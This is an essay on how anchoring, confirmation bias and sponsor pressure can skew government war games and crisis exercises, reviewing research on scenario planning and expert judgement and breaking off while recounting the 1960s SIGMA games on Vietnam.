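# Anchoring and Confirmation Bias in Government Crisis War Games

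## War games, tabletop exercises and the two biases

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict or crisis, and those decisions affect what happens next. The modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s, where von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres and the chief of the general staff introduced them to the army. Armed forces still use war games to train officers and test plans. Governments also hold tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario presented in stages. Each stage may be scripted in advance, so participants may not have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision as they would in a war game. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes such discussions from games, though many people call both war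 games.

Exercises can change what governments do. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army spent five months on a game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had estimated that 42 ships would carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France lost before British troops could make a difference. The Ministry credits the game with prompting new mobilisation plans and joint planning with Belgium.

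Grierson's game overturned an official estimate. The worry is that a war game may instead hold people to a conclusion already favoured by its sponsor, the person or body that commissions the exercise and expects to use its results. Two habits of judgement, anchoring and confirmation bias, could cause this without anyone intending it. So could the way an exercise is put together, which is the easier place to start.

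### From commission to after-action report

Officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School learn to design war games by making one for a real sponsor in eleven weeks. Their teachers, Jeff Appleget and Robert Burks, include a model agreement between sponsor and team in a chapter of Bae's *Forging Wargamers* (2022). In the model, the sponsor is the Atlantic Fleet, which wants an analysis of its own operations in support of NATO. It lists six issues, each about the fleet's ability to do something, such as safeguard convoys or fight submarines. The fleet supplies the scenario, set in the Baltic, and the players, who come from its command group and principal staff. It will also supply an expert on the adversary to advise on the design, because the student team has none.

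The question, the setting, the people and the knowledge of the enemy all come from the same source, so any independence the game has must come from its designers. This arrangement isn't improper, and the students would probably make worse choices.

Appleget and Burks tell the war-game team to restate the sponsor's objective if it is unclear, break every issue into questions that the game or earlier research must answer, and plan how to collect data on those questions. At a third meeting, the team tells the sponsor which issues it will treat lightly or drop. It also writes down its assumptions, and the sponsor must accept the final list, so that the team does not assume away something the sponsor wanted examined. This check does not catch assumptions that the sponsor and team share without noticing.

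Design also determines what the players can do. In free play, each side can choose its own actions and nobody fixes the outcome beforehand, but the designers still decide which forces exist and how much time each turn covers. A turn is one stage in which players receive information and decide what to do. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads the discussion and introduces new events, often from a prepared list that limits the participants' options. The UK Ministry of Defence warns designers against scripts that leave players too little to decide, and against building a game around a presumed answer so that its results can only confirm that answer.

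War gamers call ruling on the results of players' decisions adjudication. Under free adjudication, umpires use their professional judgement, and under rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data fixed in advance. Semi-rigid adjudication lets umpires overrule the rules, and in consensual adjudication, players and umpires decide the result together. Free adjudication lets an umpire's beliefs directly affect the results, while a rigid model contains its builders' beliefs, which are harder for the players to see. The Ministry also warns that umpires who moderate extreme results towards the average may remove evidence that bad luck could wreck a plan.

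After the exercise, the team writes an after-action report, with findings and recommendations, for the sponsor who commissioned it. In the model agreement, the fleet's game runs from 6 to 8 June 2022, and the team briefs the sponsor on 14 June and delivers the final report on 17 June. Under the British procedure, the sponsor approves the exercise's objectives and later leads on judging whether they were the right ones. American emergency exercises work in a similar way. In the *Situation Manual* template (2020) from the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), senior leaders guide the objectives and a planning team selects them. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, says the after-action report assesses performance against those objectives and lists strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. Such a report can easily omit a weakness that lies outside the objectives.

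Readers narrow the findings further. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) records the complaints of seventeen experienced war gamers who met that year under the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body. They said that stakeholders rarely read the full report, preferring the quick briefing given straight after play, and that some reports credit players with findings that did not come from any interaction between them. The group's own advice is hard to follow. It wants game directors to keep design and play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the results, but never to let those preconceptions drive the game.

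### Interference by superiors, senior players and sponsors

Stephen Downes-Martin, the research professor at the US Naval War College who chaired that group, had already written about the pressures that formal procedures leave out. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups that a game cannot succeed without, but that frequently try to change its design, sometimes during play. They are the game director's superiors, the senior players who lead the teams, and the sponsor with the sponsor's chain of command.

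Downes-Martin questions both the competence and the impartiality of senior people. He argues that they now work as managers, so whatever skill they once had at making games has decayed, while their past successes leave them overconfident. A superior may also want to give the sponsor a welcome answer, and a senior player or sponsor may be advocating an answer they held from the start. He cites three conditions that David Goodstein of the California Institute of Technology identified in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits believed they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects individual experiments to repeat precisely. Downes-Martin argues that anyone running a war game on an important question should allow for the possibility that all three hold.

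His cases come from his own career. In one, a senior leader above the director joined with the sponsor's action officer, who handled the game day to day, and changed the design in the middle of a major game over the director's objections. Nobody could then match the information from before the change with the information from after it. In another, a retired three-star officer who led a team of players redesigned the game during play and damaged the results meant for the four-star officer who had commissioned it. These cases show senior people spoiling information rather than biasing a game towards a favoured answer, which is the harm that matters more here.

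His main remedy is an interview of about an hour with the sponsor in person, with the action officer in the room. The director asks four questions in a fixed order:

1. "What do you want?" The sponsor states the aim, and the director does not argue.
2. "Why do you want it?" The director presses until the real priorities come out, along with the audiences the sponsor hopes to influence.
3. "Why don't you have it?" The answers bring up earlier failures, institutional pressures and hidden agendas.
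4. "When are you rotating out of here?" Officers change posts every year or two, and a game has little effect if its sponsor leaves before presenting the results.

The director then writes one to three pages for the sponsor to sign or correct. If a superior orders a change during play, the director explains the likely damage, obeys, and records the source of the order in the game's report.

These questions seem better at clarifying a sponsor's purpose than at testing the sponsor's beliefs. Downes-Martin prints part of a diagram from a real game about sea bases, which let forces operate from ships instead of bases ashore. Most of the sponsor's reasons in it are advantages of sea bases: they are easier to protect, easier to disperse and cause fewer political problems. A designer who builds a game on those answers could end up assuming the claims that the game should examine.

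The account is based entirely on professional experience and argument, and does not measure how often interference happens or how much it shifts results. Downes-Martin widened the idea in a later talk, *How An Opponent Wargames*. He describes an "inner" game, the one on the table, and an "outer" game in which everyone with influence over the decision at stake tries to shape the inner game's design, play, analysis and reporting. He thinks the outer game probably matters more, but calls this speculation.

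### Anchoring and confirmation bias

Even if nobody interferes, participants may lean towards an early conclusion. Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure, idea or plan on later judgements, beyond what the evidence justifies. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

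People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while the median was 512 for students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. This is perhaps closer to what happens in an exercise, where a team forms a rough view in the first turn and builds on it.

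The general anchoring effect has held up well, though the wheel-of-fortune result is less secure. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results and found a large average effect, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which stayed large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, and it also seems to be weaker when people have incentives. Weber and Röseler (2025) note that the mechanism remains unclear. The 1974 explanation was that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence of such one-way adjustment. In a war game, a sponsor's estimate is not random, so it may have a strong effect on players. But the estimate usually carries some information,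 so some movement towards it is reasonable, and only movement beyond that is anchoring.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested how people seek evidence. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. The rule was only that the numbers increase. A student who suspects that the numbers must go up by two can propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told each time that the set fits, without discovering that the guess is wrong. Proposing 1, 2, 10 would expose the mistake, because that set also fits the rule.

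Six students reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced no rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first rule was wrong. In more than half the cases where students were told a rule was wrong, they then proposed a set that still fitted it.

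Wason's students had to invent the rule as well as test it, which may be the main reason they didn't look for disproof. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but stopped when they also had to produce them. If the same is true in exercises, the staff who wrote a plan are poorly suited to test it. However, results from undergraduates solving number puzzles are weak evidence of how officials reason in a crisis, and researchers have had to test experts separately.

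### What else can look like bias

Anchoring and confirmation bias are faults of judgement, but a group can also end up with the sponsor's answer when its members judge well. In groupthink, members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. In deference to rank, people keep quiet about their doubts because they fear or respect a superior.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes a war game that FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned at the end of the Cold War to examine a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that FMC would do better to merge with part of another firm, Harsco. FMC had been discussing the General Dynamics deal for over two years, and its forceful head kept demanding that the team think again. They replayed the game several times with different starting assumptions and got the same result, until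 he gave way. When he asked why nobody had told him that the idea was so bad, an employee answered, "Because it was your idea, boss." The employees had kept quiet before the game out of deference, but the head's resistance to the results looks much more like confirmation bias.

A person can rig a game deliberately without being biased, since they may know exactly what a fair game would show. Downes-Martin and colleagues asked half their group to work out how to design a game that deceives a decision maker. Their suggestions included letting the sponsor lead Blue, the sponsor's own side, and putting advocates of the idea under test among the umpires. Other methods were to manipulate the moves of Red, the opposing force, or to leave unwelcome episodes out of the report. The list was drawn up by people who know the field, but it describes what could be done and does not count known cases. The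 group adds that people can do the same things in good faith, convinced that they are right, so the presence of an advocate among the umpires is a reason to distrust a result but does not prove fraud.

Whatever the motive, a favoured conclusion can enter at three points. It may be built into the design, when the scenario, the rules or the choice of players make one answer hard to avoid, even for players who reason faultlessly. The players may introduce it by not changing their minds when a fair game gave them good reason to. Or the game and the players may both be sound, but the people who use the results may be selective, which better design and better players would not prevent. In the summer of 1941, for example, Japan's Total War Research Institute ran a 40-day simulation whose participants concluded that Japan could lose a war against the United States within a few years, for want of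 economic power. They presented this to the prime minister and cabinet in late August. The army minister, who became prime minister two months later, forbade them to make the report public, as Downes-Martin recounts.

Lock-in means keeping a conclusion after the exercise has produced good reason to change it. It can happen among the players or the people who receive the report. A lopsided design causes harm earlier, by preventing the exercise from producing that reason.

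### Turns, repeated runs and series

Each of these faults can build up over time, but "sequential" has several meanings in war gaming, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

In each turn of a game, players receive information, make a decision and learn the result. The danger is that their interpretation of the first turn biases their judgement in every later one.

A scenario can also be run several times. The UK Ministry of Defence believes players can draw false lessons from a single run, and expects firmer conclusions from several, perhaps with different players or starting conditions. At FMC, repetition gradually weakened support for the favoured idea. But repeated runs are less informative than their number suggests when they share an assumption. If every run assumes that the enemy will attack from the north, ten runs with the same result are no evidence of whether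 it will.

Lastly, some exercises form a series over several years, in which the report on one shapes the next. The US Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war with Japan between the world wars, and Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that nothing in the real war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. A series can pass on an untested premise along with its lessons, and the officers who run a later exercise may not know that nobody ever examined it. A series can also overturn a belief. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which gamed convoy battles from 1942 to 1945, correctly concluded from its first series that German submarines were attacking from among the merchant ships, not from outside the convoy as had been believed.

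### Why agreement is not proof of bias

If a group finishes an exercise holding the view its sponsor held at the start, the group may have been stubborn, or the evidence may have supported that view. The difference is whether the group changed its beliefs as much as the evidence warranted, an amount given by Bayes' rule.

In an invented cyberattack, the players think before the first turn that a state is 60% likely to be responsible, terrorists 30%, and AI agents (AI systems acting on their own) 10%. They then receive a new report. They judge that such a report would have a probability of 0.1 if a state were responsible, 0.1 if terrorists were, and 0.8 if AI agents were. To update their beliefs, they would multiply each prior belief by the matching probability, then divide each product by the sum of the three products, which is 0.17.

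| Attacker | Belief before | Probability of the report | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | about 35% |
| Terrorists | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | about 18% |
| AI agents | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | about 47% |

AI agents are now the leading explanation, though their probability is still below 50%. A state remains twice as likely as terrorists because the report doesn't distinguish between them. A group that still puts the state at 55% has lowered its estimate by 5 points when it should have lowered it by about 25. The gap would widen if the group responded the same way to a second, independent report of the same kind. The state's probability should then fall to about 8%, but the group would put it at 50%.

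Whether the players reasoned well depends on how probable the report was under each of the three explanations. If it had been equally probable under all three, they would have been right to keep their estimate of a state attack at 60%. If it had been eight times as probable under a state attack as under either of the others, they should have raised that estimate to about 92%, and they would have been correct to agree unanimously with the sponsor's view and to hold it more confidently than before.

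Even the group at 55% may have reasoned correctly. If its members thought the report was only about twice as likely if AI agents were responsible as under the other explanations (0.19 against 0.1), then 55% is the right answer, and the dispute is over how strong the report was as evidence. An observer who hears only the final figure cannot tell this from stubbornness. The observer also needs a record of how the players rated the report, made before they announced their conclusions.

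## Experiments on scenarios and expert judgement

Several researchers have recorded what people thought before and after working with scenarios, and an observer of a crisis exercise would need a similar record. Most of this work concerns scenario planning, in which planners imagine several futures and ask how a decision would fare in each. This method is closer to a tabletop exercise than to a war game, since no opponent responds to the participants' decisions.

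### Transport planners before and after a workshop

The best evidence on working experts comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants, all invited for their expertise, included company owners, transport executives and government planners. At the first two workshops, participants judged 16 and 15 possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, with the next 30 years in mind. They said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were.

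The experts answered the same questions three times. They first answered online, a few days before the workshop and before seeing any scenario. The researchers then assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios at random, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what transport that future would need, and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be. Each expert also vetoed one to three investments as wasteful, then answered the questions again. After lunch the groups presented their results to one another and discussed which investments did well in every scenario. The experts then answered the questions for the last time.

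Experts changed many of their answers between the first round and the last. They changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 55.1% of 343 pairs of answers at the state department and in 69.5% of 285 pairs at the port. Yet average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. At the state department, the spread of answers across the four confidence levels did not change significantly, although the share in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%.

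Experts revised more than half of their answers in a day, but this is not clear evidence against lock-in because it is unknown how much of the change came from the scenarios. The workshops had no control group, since the agencies wanted to use everyone's views in their planning. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give slightly different answers anyway, especially on a fine scale. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, which may be why more answers changed at the port.

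The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, the researchers compared 404 pairs of answers, one given before the workshop and one after the morning session, when each expert had worked with only one scenario. The experts had changed 288 of them (71.3%), and 47.2% of the changes favoured the investment. That share was 62.9% (39 of 62) where the expert's group had rated the investment useful in its scenario, and 31.4% (22 of 70) where the group had rated it wasteful. An expert's opinion of an investment therefore seems to have depended partly on which scenario the expert happened to be given.

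Some of this movement could be reasonable, because a scenario may remind an expert of an overlooked use for a rail line. But a scenario is a supposition and gives no evidence that the future it describes will happen. If one scenario can move opinion in this way, a sponsor who chooses an exercise's only scenario also chooses the direction in which opinion is likely to move. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the experts whose answers changed had also voted on which investments were useful or wasteful. The pairs are also not independent observations, because a few dozen people gave all the answers at each workshop.

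The answers that experts had given with the most confidence changed least. After one scenario, about 36% of these answers had changed at both workshops, compared with roughly 70% of the others at the state department and 76% at the port. This difference is consistent with people discounting a scenario that conflicts with a firm opinion, but also with the confident experts having better grounds for their opinions. Phadnis and colleagues add another explanation, that someone already at the top of the scale can't give a more favourable answer, so the scale can't record some changes.

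At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for later decisions. They chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after considering several scenarios. However, the questionnaire identified the more flexible options, and after a day spent on uncertain futures the participants could probably guess which answer would look wise.

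### Conflicting results from students

Before these workshops, Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as a firm's profit margin and put a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident, but the study had no control group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none.

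The two experiments also measured different things. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021), which reviews 16 publications on the subject, reports that Kuhn and Sniezek's students gave wider ranges after reading a high and a low scenario, yet felt more confident. These results are consistent, because someone who says "between 5 and 50" can feel surer of being right than someone who says "20". In another of Schoemaker's tests, students who wrote extreme high and low scenarios narrowed their ranges, perhaps because they found the extremes hard to believe. So adding a contrasting scenario may not lead people to consider a wider range of outcomes if it looks far-fetched.

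In a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol, which Crawford also reviews, corporate planners and students who read several scenarios forecast no more accurately than people who read none, and they were just as surprised by their errors. Several experiments in Crawford's review also found that forecasts followed the scenario. Kuhn and Sniezek's students forecast higher numbers after reading a scenario in which the numbers rose and lower ones after reading one in which they fell, and the gap widened the further ahead they forecast. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül found a similar pattern in 2013 with best-case and worst-case scenarios. These findings fit what happened at the port, and here at least two of the studies had control groups.

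*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the most favourable result. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and reducing framing bias doesn't show that people became more willing to give up a favoured conclusion.

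The studies in Crawford's review can't show whether experts respond to scenarios differently from students, because researchers generally tested students in laboratories for a day or less and experts at their workplaces over weeks or months. Any difference between the two groups could come from the setting or the time they had rather than their expertise.

### Vivid futures and opening briefings

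Exercises can mislead in ways other than lock-in. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts' forecasts, described several scenario exercises in a 2005 book. In two, experts considered how a country might improve or deteriorate over the next few years. According to Crawford, they gave the extreme outcomes higher probabilities after working through the scenarios than before. In another, experts considered how history might have gone differently. The probabilities they gave the alternatives one by one added up to more than the probability they gave the whole set.

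That last result is a logical error, whatever the facts are. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a power cut was an attack. Asked separately about a foreign state, a criminal gang and an insider, the official gives each 10%. If these are the only possibilities and exclude one another, the estimates now add up to a 30% chance of an attack, though the official has learned nothing new. Tetlock's explanation is that scenarios make outcomes easier to imagine, and people mistake this for a sign that they are likely. A crisis exercise could have the same effect on its participants, who may leave thinking that the crisis they rehearsed is more probable, which would help a sponsor who wants money to prepare for it.

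The effect may begin before anyone discusses a scenario. For the thesis, Crawford wrote high-threat and low-threat versions of short descriptions of organisations, including a university, a zoo and a confectionery company, and tested how readers then developed scenarios. Even small changes in the information led to several biases in their thinking. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* (Crawford, 2023) draws on nine studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students on three continents. It concludes that every workshop is open to such influence, and that even the choice of background material has a strong effect.

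Nine studies cannot establish a claim about "every workshop", and the summary of this work gives neither sample sizes nor effect sizes. Crawford describes the influence as emotional priming, meaning that the opening material puts people in a mood that affects their later thinking. There is reason to be careful about that mechanism, because Alempaki and co-authors primed people with positive or negative experiences in a series of experiments with over 1,900 participants and found no systematic effect on their willingness to take risks. A simpler account of Crawford's results is that a threatening briefing contains information, and readers use it. Under either explanation a one-sided briefing would skew the discussion, so the practical problem for exercise designers is much the same.

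### The pull of the first explanation

None of the experiments described so far isolates the order in which people consider ideas, which matters a great deal in an exercise played in turns. The classic experiment on this is Craig Anderson's from 1982, which Litchfield and Fan (2007) describe in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*. Participants read data on how much individual firefighters liked risk and how well they did the job. Some then explained in writing why risk-takers make better firefighters, and others why they make worse ones. Afterwards, Anderson told them that the data were invented.

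Even after learning that the evidence was fictional, people who had written one explanation still believed in a stronger relationship than people who had written none. This is a small-scale example of lock-in. Anderson asked some of those who had written one explanation to explain the opposite relationship as well. This weakened the effect considerably, but they still leaned towards whatever they had explained first. Asking people to describe both possible relationships before they saw any data worked equally well on their later judgements.

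Litchfield and Fan wanted to know whether it is better to produce explanations one after another or together. They gave 204 psychology students a short case about a burger chain whose manager complains that the staff steal food, and assigned them at random to three groups. One group gave a single explanation. Another gave an explanation, then had to imagine that it was wrong and give a different one. The third had to develop two good explanations from the outset. A second experiment, with 219 business students, added accounts, a meal policy and a plan of the store.

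In both experiments, students who gave two explanations were less willing than students who gave one to act without more information. This modest effect was the most consistent benefit. In the first experiment they also wanted to ask a wider range of questions, but in the second, where the case came with more material, they didn't. The researchers suggest that two good explanations can leave people feeling that they already have enough information. An exercise with thick briefing books might have the same problem.

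Students who developed both explanations together were more confident in their second one than students who produced them in sequence, and no less confident in their first. But in the first experiment the students who developed both together also wanted to ask fewer questions, and in the second experiment people who were more confident in their second explanation were more willing to act without looking further. The added confidence may therefore not be a point in favour of raising rival explanations early. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because only the sequential group was asked to imagine that their first explanation was wrong.

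Across all the students who gave two explanations, confidence in the first stayed about one point higher on a 13-point scale. This could be because people naturally write down their best idea first. The case had no correct answer, and Litchfield and Fan did not ask for a final verdict, so they could not tell whether either method leads to better judgements. Anderson's result is firmer evidence about a game played in turns. It implies that when players explain an event in the first turn, their explanation gains an advantage that later evidence has to overcome, even if nobody has a stake in that explanation.

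### Officials who read evidence for a living

Government exercises draw on civil servants, whose training might protect them. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested this on 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the British ministry for foreign aid. They adapted an experiment in which everyone sees the same four numbers with different labels. In one version, the numbers are the results of a trial of a skin cream:

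| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which the respondents did not see, shows that people did worse with the cream. The number 223 misleads anyone in a hurry because it is much larger than 75 and 107. In the other version, the rows were places that did or did not raise the minimum wage, and the columns showed whether the incomes of the poorest 40% rose or fell. The researchers also swapped the column labels for half the respondents, so that the correct answer was sometimes welcome and sometimes not.

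Sixty-five percent of the staff answered the skin cream question correctly, but only 45% did so on the minimum wage question, which is worse than guessing. Economists did better than others on both topics, but people who worked on poverty did no better than their colleagues.

The researchers also asked respondents to rate their views on inequality on a ten-point scale. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, the strongest supporters of equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than people with neutral views. When the data showed that it helped the poor, the strongest supporters of unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to do so. This is fairly pure confirmation bias, because respondents only had to say which conclusion the study supported and were free to think the study wrong.

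Still, these effects are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the topics, so most of that gap must have another cause. One possible cause is that the minimum-wage text was more complicated. As they expected, the researchers found no link between politics and answers about skin cream, but only about 240 people saw each version of that question, too few to rule out a link as strong as the one for the minimum wage.

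The same staff showed a much larger framing effect. They read about a disease expected to infect 12,000 people and chose between a treatment with a certain result and a gamble. Only 22% preferred the gamble when the certain result was described as saving 4,000 people, compared with 65% when it was described as 8,000 people dying. Officials in a crisis exercise also make choices based on sentences like these, which the design team has to word.

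Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussion helps. At a retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered the questions alone in the morning, and 39 pairs answered them again together in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum-wage table rose by 12%, but the framing effect did not shrink. The improvement may be partly due to answering a second time. The researchers think discussion helps when one person can show the other the right answer, as with a table of numbers. Crisis decisions seldom have an answer that can be shown in this way, and in groupthink, discussion makes decisions worse.

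### Anchors in a crisis

In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) tested anchoring on a crisis estimate. In the spring of 2021 they surveyed 460 members of the public, 50 government or non-profit workers, and 21 experts in humanitarian crises. Participants estimated the average sum that the United Nations had allocated to each country for its response to COVID-19. Before answering, some saw a low figure of $60,000 and others a high one of $58 million, the smallest and largest sums that any country had received.

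| Group | Mean estimate after the low figure | Mean estimate after the high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | $30.32 million | $87.66 million |
| Government and non-profit workers | $11.42 million | $86.1 million |
| Crisis experts | $11.42 million | $17.96 million |

The high figure raised estimates significantly in all three groups. After seeing it, the public and the government workers gave average estimates higher than the largest sum any country received. The anchors were real allocations, so some movement towards them was reasonable, but such a wide gap between people who had seen different figures is harder to justify.

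The experts look much less affected, but only 19 of them answered this question, and the statistical test found no significant difference between the groups. The paper also gives the same mean, $11.42 million, for two groups, which may be a misprint. The experiment does show that professional experience didn't make people immune.

The test of confirmation bias gave a different result. Participants decided whether to let a company field-test an AI system for crisis assessment, then chose which articles to read from a list of ten, half in favour of such systems and half against. Members of the public picked more articles that supported their decision than opposed it (1.75 versus 1.38 on average). Government workers also picked more supporting articles, and experts picked slightly more opposing ones, but neither difference was significant. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that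 experts question their own choices. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 21 experts and found no significant difference between the groups.

### A short training session for risk analysts

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a larger sample of experts. Many governments regularly publish an assessment of national risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorism. In 2022 the researchers tested 71 contributors to one of these assessments at its closing conference, in a European country they agreed not to name. These contributors made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The researchers compared them with 118 master's students in related subjects. After removing incomplete questionnaires, they had 56 analysts and 116 students.

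Some questions were based on Wason's card selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The rest asked participants how they would test whether one thing causes another. The questions covered both national risks and everyday matters. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students in both areas, which surprised the researchers, who had expected expertise to help only within its own field. But even after training, when their average bias score was lowest, the analysts made the biased choice on more than a third of the questions.

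The training took about 40 minutes, with a 15-minute lecture on biases and a group exercise in which participants decided whether a racing team should compete. The case is a disguised version of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and shows how easily people look only at the evidence that suits them. The participants answered a second set of questions immediately afterwards. Confirmation bias had fallen by a similar, moderate amount in both groups.

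The researchers gave the two sets of questions in opposite orders to different halves of each group, so the improvement can't be due to an easier second set. But people may have improved simply because they had just done similar puzzles, and the study had no untrained group that could have revealed this. Participants were also retested immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge as evidence that such training improves decisions in the field.

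People's scores on the everyday questions were also only weakly related to their scores on the risk questions, with a correlation of 0.19. If performance on one set of written questions is such a poor predictor of performance on another, a good score on either is unlikely to predict much about how the same person will behave in a crisis meeting.

Asking people how biased they are would not help much. Both groups thought they were less biased than the average person, before and after the training, and their opinions of themselves were unrelated to their scores. A facilitator who ends an exercise by asking whether anyone held on to an early idea for too long should give the replies little weight.

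### From these experiments to a crisis exercise

All of these experiments took place in workshops, classrooms or online surveys, not in war games. Paulus and colleagues call for research on bias in real crisis responses and training exercises. Until there is more of it, the experiments are evidence about war games only to the extent that a game resembles the tasks they tested.

War games most resemble these experiments when a player reads something and makes a judgement. A situation report with an early casualty estimate is much like a survey question with an anchor in it, and officials will probably respond to both in much the same way. The same goes for a choice presented in lives saved or lives lost, or for data on a question that divides people politically. These effects would appear in the first turn, even without pressure from a superior.

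The findings on scenarios need more careful interpretation, because players in an exercise are right to accept the facilitator's announcement that the power grid has failed and to act on it. They make a mistake only if they afterwards treat a day spent on a grid failure as evidence that one is likely. Tetlock's results suggest that people do this, and the results from the port suggest that they may also come to favour whatever would have been useful in the scenario. Both risks affect the after-action report more than the play itself.

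Players in a war game also see the results of their decisions, which participants in the experiments did not. The transport planners never found out whether a rail line they had backed lost money, but a player who misjudges an opponent may lose a fleet in the next turn. Such a loss could lead the player to abandon an early conclusion faster than discussion would. It could also make the player hold to it more firmly, if they have already defended the plan in front of colleagues and committed forces to it. The experiments don't show which is more common.

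The transport planners answered anonymous questionnaires and were not accountable for their answers. An official who would change an answer on a form may not reverse a position taken in front of a minister, so the high rates of change at the workshops probably overstate how often people would change their minds aloud.

The experiments were also short, with most of the controlled ones ending within a day or so. Phadnis and colleagues point out that organisations that use scenarios continually may respond differently from experts who use them once. So far, only the history of multi-year series of exercises can show whether a government holds on to a conclusion from one exercise to the next.

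## The SIGMA games on Vietnam in the 1960s

The Joint War Games Agency, which ran political and military games for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, held the SIGMA games at the Pentagon between 1962 and 1967 to examine the conflict in Southeast Asia. The first game began in Laos, and the fighting spread to Vietnam. Afterwards, the Red team said it had aimed to win even if that took years, while Blue seemed to aim only at not losing. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the lesson drawn at the time, that American troops sent into such a situation "will be there for some time".

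Schneider and Ganz, who work on war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argue that the series gave a consistent and accurate warning that had almost no effect. The two 1964 games are the best test of this claim, because President Johnson's administration was then deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam and several of his advisers took part.

### The two games of 1964

Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the State Department, believed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, if American bombing threatened its industry. A committee of 12 officials under Robert Johnson, also of the State Department, studied this idea in February 1964 and concluded that it would not work. This account comes from *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* by Harold Ford, a well-placed but not neutral witness, since he was a CIA officer who played in the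 first game of 1964.

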